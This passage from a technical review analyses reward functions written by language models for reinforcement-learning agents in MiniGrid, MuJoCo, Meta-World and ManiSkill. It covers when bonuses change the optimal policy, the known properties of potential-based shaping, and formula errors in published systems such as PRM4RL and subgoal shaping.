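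However, the agent's view of the grid does not include a clock, so it could not easily learn to wait for step 502. If its only options were to open the door immediately or never, it would earn 3.70 by never opening it.

### Bonuses that the robot collects once

A milestone bonus of 0.2 can reverse a choice only if the task returns of the two options differ by less than 0.2. Suppose the door is already open, the goal is 20 steps away, and the robot can collect an unnecessary key on its tenth step. Going straight to the goal is worth 0.80, and the bonus for the key is worth 0.18 after discounting. The detour gives a higher total return as long as it adds no more than 22 steps. With a 22-step detour, the robot would take more than twice as long as necessary but still reach the goal.

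In DoorKey itself, the bonuses for the key and the door have almost no effect on the best route. The door is locked, so every successful robot collects both bonuses. They can only affect the timing, and the goal outweighs them there, because picking up the key one step sooner raises the return by about 0.002, while reaching the goal one step later lowers it by about 0.01.

This also explains how a milestone bonus approximates potential-based shaping. A potential of 0.202 for having picked up the key would give the same 0.2 at the pickup, then subtract 0.002 on each further step and 0.202 at the goal. The generated functions leave out these deductions. If the agent must reach the milestone to succeed, leaving them out adds nearly the same amount to the return of every successful policy, so it rarely changes how those policies rank.

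Hounwanou and colleagues recommend that designers of such systems either use a potential or explain why they need a more general reward. A designer can easily justify the two milestones in DoorKey because every route to the goal includes them. The holding bonus has no comparable justification, since it rewards the robot for not doing the next part of the task.

The function must also record that it has given the bonus. If a robot could drop the key and pick it up again for another 0.2, repeating this every two steps would be worth about 10. Haiku's code prevents this with a flag.

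Choosing the milestones is harder when a task contains objects that the robot does not need. In one test, the researchers removed text descriptions of events, such as a key being picked up, from the information given to Haiku and its functions. Average success on KeyCorridor rose from 55.2% to 86.8%, with five runs per condition. After examining the functions, the researchers suggest that descriptions of events involving irrelevant objects had led Haiku to write overly specific rewards. Removing the descriptions made almost no difference on DoorKey, because the function still had access to what the robot was carrying.

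### Misread actions

Haiku also made more basic mistakes, such as using the wrong number for an action or reading information that the environment does not provide. In MiniGrid, for example, action 0 turns the robot left and action 1 turns it right, but a function might treat them as moves in those directions.

A bonus that depends on nonexistent information may never trigger, in which case the agent trains on the task reward alone and the best policy stays the same. But a bonus of 0.02 for "moving right" that actually rewards turning right is as dangerous as the forward bonus, because the agent can collect 2.0 by spinning on the spot.

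Wang and colleagues describe their audit of these failures as qualitative, but they give counts for a sample of 49 functions that had gone through revision. They labelled 23 as reward flooding and 17 as misunderstandings of the environment or its interface. The other nine were rare or mixed cases, including one in which the bonuses were too small to help. Because the sample includes only functions that went through revision, we cannot tell from it how often Haiku's functions fail. The counts also combine the grid worlds, where misunderstandings were the most common failure, with MuJoCo, where flooding was.

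Flooding is also harder to recognise in the code. A second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the same functions independently and agreed with the researchers on all 17 misunderstandings but only 15 of the 23 cases of flooding. The label may be difficult to apply because it doesn't always mean that a bonus defeats the task. The researchers also use it for the 0.01 holding bonus, although finishing is still the best policy with that bonus at γ = 0.99.

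### A changed optimum or failed learning

A low success rate can mean that the reward has a different optimal policy from the task, or that the agent has not found the optimal policy. Agents trained on the task reward alone succeeded only 2.3% of the time on the larger DoorKey grid. This is clearly the second case, because the task reward defines the task and its optimal policy is therefore correct.

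The two DoorKey functions with per-step bonuses show that generated rewards can fail whether or not they change the best policy. Under the forward bonus, the best policy is to keep collecting the bonus, and the agent succeeded in about 5% of episodes. Under Haiku's first printed attempt, the best policy is still to finish the task, but the agent succeeded in only 29% of episodes during a 500-episode trial. Some of that shortfall may come from the short trial, and some from the holding bonus, which reduces what the agent loses by delaying while it is still learning. The success rates alone do not show which function changes the best policy.

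The FourRooms result is harder to interpret because the researchers do not print the reward functions. They suggest that the bonuses interfered with exploration, which is plausible because even the agents with the correct reward were far from optimal, succeeding only 27.2% of the time. One-time bonuses for entering rooms, for example, could send an agent on detours, but an agent that followed the optimal policy would normally still reach the goal afterwards. The drop to 19.9% therefore looks more like worse learning than a change in the optimal policy, but confirming this would require the code.

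When the researchers trained agents for 4,500 episodes instead of 3,000, average success with reward functions generated in a single attempt stayed at about 58% on the larger DoorKey grid but rose from 31.2% to 54.8% on KeyCorridor. The gain suggests that many of the KeyCorridor agents had been learning slowly. The lack of a gain on DoorKey could mean that the rewards changed the optimal policy or that the agents had stopped exploring.

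The size of a bonus alone can determine whether agents succeed. On the small DoorKey grid, agents succeeded 100% of the time when RND's novelty bonus had a weight of 0.01, but 14.8% with a weight of 0.1 and 4.5% with 0.5. We cannot calculate the optimum as we did for the other bonuses, because the novelty bonus depends on what the agent has already seen. On the larger grid, none of the three weights brought success above 1%, and adding RND to Haiku's functions lowered success from 58.3% to 0.1%.

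A more direct test would start with an agent that already solves the task and keep training it on the generated reward. If the agent gradually stops finishing the task, some other behaviour probably earns more reward. If it keeps finishing, the earlier failure was more likely due to poor exploration. Wang and colleagues did not run this test. They also used PPO throughout, so some of the failures may come from that algorithm rather than the rewards.

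### Revising the functions

In the third condition, Haiku revised each function up to three times. An agent trained on the function for 500 episodes. If it succeeded less than 95% of the time, Haiku received the code, the success rate, the average reward and a diagnosis. The researchers then trained a new agent from scratch on the final function.

On the larger DoorKey grid, revision raised average success from 58.3% to 97.6%. On KeyCorridor, it raised average success from 31.2% to 86.7%, although individual runs ranged from 19% to 100%. Repetitions of the standard method on KeyCorridor, with three to five runs each, averaged 71%, 55% and 53%, so the 86.7% figure is uncertain. On FourRooms, the revised functions still did worse than the task reward alone.

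The revision prompt also included a fixed list of common mistakes, which warned against per-step bonuses, confusing the action numbers and making bonuses too weak. The researchers removed parts of this feedback to find out what produced the improvement.

| Feedback to Haiku | DoorKey 8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| The same, plus the fixed list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
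| The same, plus a diagnosis of the current function | 97.6% | 86.7% |

The fixed list clearly helped on KeyCorridor. Its advantage on DoorKey could be due to chance, as could the further gain from the diagnosis on both tasks. The experiment did not test the three warnings separately, so we do not know how much of the improvement came from the warning against per-step bonuses.

The printed DoorKey run suggests that the list matters. Success in the short trials rose from 29% to 67% and then 78% across the three versions of the reward. The detector for reward hacking triggers only when success is below 20%, and the one for weak bonuses only when it is below 10%. A third detector, for stalled learning, needs more than 1,000 episodes. By these thresholds, none could have triggered on any of the three versions. Haiku removed the holding bonus anyway, perhaps because the fixed list warned against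 it.

### When the detector is wrong

The detector for reward hacking flags an agent when its average reward is above 0.5 and its success rate is below 20%. It correctly flags the agent that walked in circles, but it can also flag an agent that is making progress. Suppose an agent trained on the final DoorKey function has learned everything except the last walk to the goal, so it opens the door in every episode but reaches the goal in only 10% of them. It earns 0.5 per episode from the two milestones and an average of nearly 0.1 from the goal, which is enough for the detector to report reward hacking.

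False alarms like these may have reduced success. When the researchers switched off the detector, average success rose from 71% to 100% on KeyCorridor and changed little on the larger DoorKey grid, from 93% to 95%. Each figure comes from only three runs. In another experiment, however, raising the detector's reward threshold from 0.5 to 1.0, which should also reduce false alarms, lowered success on KeyCorridor from 53% to 48%, with an uncertainty interval of roughly ±50 points.

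The error is much clearer in two MuJoCo tasks, where a simulated cheetah runs and a one-legged robot hops. These tasks have no definition of success, so the software recorded a success rate of zero every time, while average rewards were around 2,000. The detector therefore reported reward hacking after every trial, and Haiku responded by removing useful parts of its reward functions.

The researchers replaced the detector on these tasks with one that checks whether the agent's return is falling or has stopped rising. This eliminated the false alarms but did not reliably improve the results. On the hopping task, training for 1,600 episodes on the original reward gave an average return of 882, compared with 525 for the revision method with the faulty detector and the same total number of episodes. Generated bonuses did help without any revision on one of the two MuJoCo arm tasks, where functions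 from a single attempt raised success from 65.0% to 77.0%.

### Stronger models and simple selection

Wang and colleagues also ran matched-prompt comparisons on Anthropic's Haiku 4.5, its larger Opus 5, and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The effects varied by task and model, and none of the six comparisons was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It is therefore unclear from this study whether a stronger model would make fewer of these mistakes.

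Generating several reward functions and keeping the best one works nearly as well as revision. With three independent attempts and the same total number of training episodes, success reached 92.3% on the larger DoorKey grid and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. Neither figure differs significantly from the result with revision. A small Eureka-style population search, limited to four calls to the language model, was also competitive.

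## When the language model writes the potential instead

None of the generated reward terms printed in the studies of Eureka, Text2Reward and MiniGrid has the potential form. A designer can enforce that form by asking the language model only for Φ, an estimate of progress. Fixed code then computes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) and adds it to the task reward. The optimal policies should then stay the same, however poor the estimate is. Several research groups have built systems like this, but some made mistakes in the fixed code.

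### Subtasks and a progress function

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, describe a system called PRM4RL, which first appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. For each robot task, GPT-4o writes a list of subtasks such as "grasp object", a function that works out which subtask the robot is on, and a progress function. Progress is the number of finished subtasks plus a fraction for the current one, so a robot halfway through its third subtask has Φ = 2.5. The agent trains on

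γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + (a bonus if s′ counts as success).

The success bonus is the task reward. The agent also receives an encoded description of its current subtask as part of its observations.

The researchers tested PRM4RL on ten Meta-World tasks and five ManiSkill tasks, with five runs each. It did better than Text2Reward and the other baselines on nearly all of them. On two of the hardest tasks, lifting an object out of a hole and standing a peg upright, PRM4RL succeeded almost 100% of the time and the baselines less than 15%. The comparison with Text2Reward is not quite even, because for seven of the tasks the researchers reused its published reward functions, which came from the older GPT-4.

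The paper also compares versions of the system that each differ in one part. The table includes ELLM, an earlier method adapted to use the same subtask descriptions.

| Method | Subtask descriptions | Reward | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRM4RL | Yes | Potential-form progress and success bonus | Best on nearly all tasks |
| Expert reward | Yes | Benchmark's dense reward | Much worse, and about the same as without descriptions |
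| No descriptions | No | Same as PRM4RL | Slower learning, but still better than Text2Reward |
| Raw progress | Yes | Φ itself on every step | Success rises, then falls while reward keeps growing |
| ELLM | Yes | Reward for each finished subtask | Much slower learning |

Without the descriptions, agents learned more slowly and did much worse on tasks they had not trained on, so the potential form can't account for the whole gain over Text2Reward. The descriptions don't account for all of it either, because the version without them still beat Text2Reward. But that version also differs from Text2Reward in other ways, such as the division into subtasks, so the remaining gain may not all come from the potential form.

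The raw-progress version comes closest to testing the form itself, because it uses the same Φ and the same descriptions. Its agents earned more and more reward while succeeding less and less often, which is what we would expect if the reward had a different optimal policy from the task. The test is less clean than it could be because Zhang and colleagues say only that this version uses the progress function directly as the reward, not whether it kept the success bonus.

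### Two errors in a printed potential

The progress function they print, for picking up an object and moving it to a goal, suggests how this could happen. Progress should rise from 2 to 3 in the third subtask, carrying the object. The code sets total progress to 1 instead of 4 in the fourth, when the task is complete.

Suppose the robot has carried the object 30 cm and is holding it 8 cm from the goal, just outside the 7 cm that counts as success. Progress is then about 2.7. If the agent receives Φ on every step and γ is 0.99, holding the object there forever yields a discounted return of 270, while completing the task and staying there yields 100. Without a large success bonus, the best policy is to keep holding the object just outside the success threshold.

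The same error cancels in the potential form. Holding the object short of the goal earns −0.027 per step, which adds up to −2.7. Completing the task earns 0.99 × 1 − 2.7 = −1.71 immediately and −0.01 on each later step, which also adds up to −2.7. The two policies then differ only in the success bonus, so the robot should complete the task.

The code's other error affects the start of the carrying stage. The code divides the remaining distance by the distance the object has moved so far, when it should divide by the object's original distance from the goal. When the robot has lifted the object 2 cm and the goal is 30 cm away, progress is 2 + (1 − 30/2) = −12. Before the lift it was about 1, so lifting the object brings a penalty of about 13. The robot recovers this penalty as it carries the object towards the goal, and the optimal policy is still to lift it. But an agent early in training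 could easily learn to leave the object on the table.

### End states in PRM4RL

The theorem that Zhang and colleagues state for their reward omits the terminal condition. The omission hardly matters in Meta-World's 500-step episodes, because with γ = 0.99 the leftover term is at most 0.0066 times the final potential, or about 0.02 for a potential of 3.

In ManiSkill, success ends the episode by default. If Φ is 1 at success and γ is 0.8, the researchers' setting for one of their two learning algorithms, the robot gains an extra 0.8 on its last step. This only gives it more incentive to finish. But keeping a nonzero potential at the end of an episode could be harmful in a task that can also end in failure, as in Grześ's example with two endings. If a failed end state kept a potential of 2.7, failing would be the better choice whenever the success bonus was below 1.36.

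### A bonus for changing subgoals

The system proposed by Hounwanou and colleagues has a harder problem, because its potential depends on a subgoal that changes during the episode. A language model plans up to 12 subgoals. At each step, it also gives a score between 0 and 1 for how close the agent is to completing the current subgoal, g. The potential Φ(s, g) is this score multiplied by a constant c, and the published shaping term is

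F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

As long as g stays the same, the terms telescope. Suppose, however, that the subgoal changes from g to g′ when the agent arrives in s′ after step t, counting from 0. The agent has just received γΦ(s′, g), but the next step subtracts Φ(s′, g′). The discounted sum therefore keeps

γᵗ⁺¹[Φ(s′, g) − Φ(s′, g′)].

An agent that has just completed a subgoal has a high score for it and usually a low score for the next one, so this leftover effectively rewards switching subgoals. The paper's proof applies the 1999 theorem to states that include the subgoal, but for such states the potential form is γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), with the new subgoal in the first term. The paper's numerical check could not reveal the difference because its three-state task has no subgoals. For the same reason, setting the potential to zero in the end state repaired that example but is not enough here.

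The paper's audit of plans suggests the bonus could matter. Qwen-2.5, a small open model, wrote plans for 20 MiniGrid tasks, averaging 8 subgoals per plan, compared with about 3.6 in plans written by people. On average, 5.3 of the model's subgoals per plan matched nothing in the human plan. The audit matched subgoals by shared vocabulary, so some of these may be useful steps described in different words. Others look unnecessary, such as turning left to face a wall.

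Suppose the goal is 10 steps away, but the plan begins with five needless subgoals of four steps each. The agent's score is 0.1 when it starts a subgoal and 0.9 when it completes one. The task reward is 1 at the goal, γ is 0.99, and the potential is zero in the end state. The table gives the total return for going straight to the goal and for completing the needless subgoals first.

| Route | Task reward only | Published term, c = 0.05 | Published term, c = 1 | Corrected term, c = 1 |
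|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 0.914 | 0.909 | 0.814 | 0.814 |
| Five needless subgoals first | 0.747 | 0.920 | 4.198 | 0.647 |

With the published term, the detour has a higher return than going straight to the goal whenever c is above about 0.047. With c = 1, the five switches are worth about 3.55, far more than the task reward. The corrected term lowers both returns by 0.1, so going straight to the goal remains the best policy.

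Replanning could let an agent collect bonuses endlessly by failing to complete subgoals. The algorithm can request a new plan when the agent doesn't complete a subgoal within a set number of steps. An agent could bring its score up to 0.9, wait for the replan, receive a new subgoal with a score of 0.1, and start again. If each cycle took 20 steps and the agent repeated it forever, the bonuses would be worth about 3.6c, which is more than going to the goal if c is above about 0.25.

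### Correcting the term

The corrected term uses the new subgoal for the new state:

F = γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g).

The next step subtracts exactly Φ(s′, g′), so the terms cancel whether the agent completed the subgoal or the planner replaced it. The published algorithm calculates the reward before checking whether the subgoal is complete, so the calculation would have to come after any change of plan instead. This needs no extra scoring, because the next step uses Φ(s′, g′) anyway. As with any changing potential, the program should store that score and reuse it in the next step, because the model might score the same state differently a second time.

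The correction preserves the optimal policy but can discourage a learning agent from completing subgoals. Suppose c = 1 and the last step of a subgoal raises the score from 0.7 to 0.9. The published term gives 0.19 for this step. The corrected term gives 0.99 × 0.1 − 0.7 = −0.60, because the agent's score on the next subgoal is only 0.1. Adding the number of completed subgoals to the score, as PRM4RL does with subtasks, fixes this. The same step then earns 0.99 × 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.39, and the terms still cancel.

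No experiment has yet shown how the published term affects training. Hounwanou and colleagues ran a pilot on a 6×6 DoorKey grid with c = 0, which switches shaping off, because scoring every step with their model would have taken weeks on an ordinary processor. The agents completed no subgoals in three runs, because the software recognised a completed subgoal by phrases like "pick up", while the plans contained phrases like "Turn left to face east again". Agents with the planner reached the goal 9.3% of the time and ordinary PPO agents 28.1%, with wide, overlapping uncertainty intervals after only 30,000 steps of training. The researchers suggest having a language model decide when a subgoal is complete. That could let agents progress through their plans, but with the published shaping term switched on, they would also start receiving the bonuses.

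An earlier system has a smaller error of the same kind. *Extracting Heuristics from Large Language Models for Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bhambri, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2024) uses the number of completed subgoals in a model's plan as the potential, but its formula, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), omits the discount factor. If each subgoal adds 1 to the potential and the potential keeps its value at the end of the episode, the formula gives a bonus of 1 for every subgoal completed, as large as the task reward. Like the milestone bonuses in DoorKey, these bonuses do little harm when every subgoal is necessary, but a bonus for an unnecessary subgoal could make a long detour worthwhile.

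People wrote the shaping formulas, so the language model didn't cause any of these errors. Correcting a formula once would fix it for every task that uses it, but when a model writes the whole reward, someone has to check each new program.

### What the potential form costs

A correct formula doesn't make a potential useful, as the experiments with shifted potentials showed. Hounwanou and colleagues acknowledge that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily, so a team that can run only a short training run may end up with a useless agent.

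The quality of the potential depends on which language model is used and what it is asked to produce. *Improving Sample Efficiency of Reinforcement Learning with Background Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of getting a potential from a model: asking it to write code, to choose between pairs of recorded behaviours, or to suggest goals. All three sped up learning in grid worlds, but the code version was less stable on some new tasks and lost the most performance when GPT-3.5 replaced GPT-4. Potentials can also come from models that compare images. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026), agents still learned to open a door when every comparison was deliberately wrong, though they learned more slowly at first.

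The potential form also requires a task reward. If R is zero everywhere, a potential-form term gives every policy the same return, so there is nothing to optimise. Someone who wants a simulated robot to do a back flip must first write a test for a completed flip, or use a reward that doesn't have the potential form. PRM4RL avoids this difficulty because its benchmarks already include a test for success. The form also preserves gaps in the task reward, such as those DrEureka's safety terms were meant to fill.

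Such cases fit the advice from Hounwanou and colleagues to justify explicitly any form other than potential-based shaping. The absence of a task reward is a good justification. Faster learning could be one too, but it needs evidence that the gain comes from abandoning the potential-based form and is worth the risk of changing the optimal policy.

### A deliberate departure

*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a justification for language-model agents that carry out long tasks in simulated households and science laboratories. For each task, a model turns one successful example into a list of milestones with values from 0 to 1. A second model, which receives no further training, judges which milestone the agent has reached, and that milestone's value is the potential.

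Zhao and colleagues start with the usual term, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), but discount later rewards by γρ instead of γ, where ρ is between 0 and 1. If ρ is 1, the intermediate potentials cancel, so two attempts of equal length that start and end in the same way earn the same total, even if one made steady progress and the other wandered. The researchers want to reward the steady one, so they choose a smaller ρ and acknowledge that the result does not preserve the optimal policy.

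For an agent that discounts by γρ, the shaping term exceeds the potential form by γ(1 − ρ)Φ(s′). The excess is a per-step bonus for being in a high-potential state, like the one that remains when a designer omits the discount factor. Suppose γ is 1 and ρ is 0.9. An agent can either move at once to a state with potential 0.4 and stay stuck there, or work for 20 steps with no visible progress and then succeed. Getting stuck is worth 0.4. Success brings a reward of 1 and a final potential of 1, but discounting reduces their total to 2 × 0.9¹⁹, or 0.27, so the agent should choose to get stuck.

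That example is unfavourable to the method, since most tasks show some progress along the way. In tests with three agents and two environments, Zhao and colleagues' method raised success rates by 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points, with an average of 5.1, over GRPO, a training method that reinforces attempts scoring above their group's average. The GRPO baseline used only success or failure as the reward, so some or all of the gain may come from having a progress score. Training the same agents with ρ = 1 would show how much the departure from the potential form adds.
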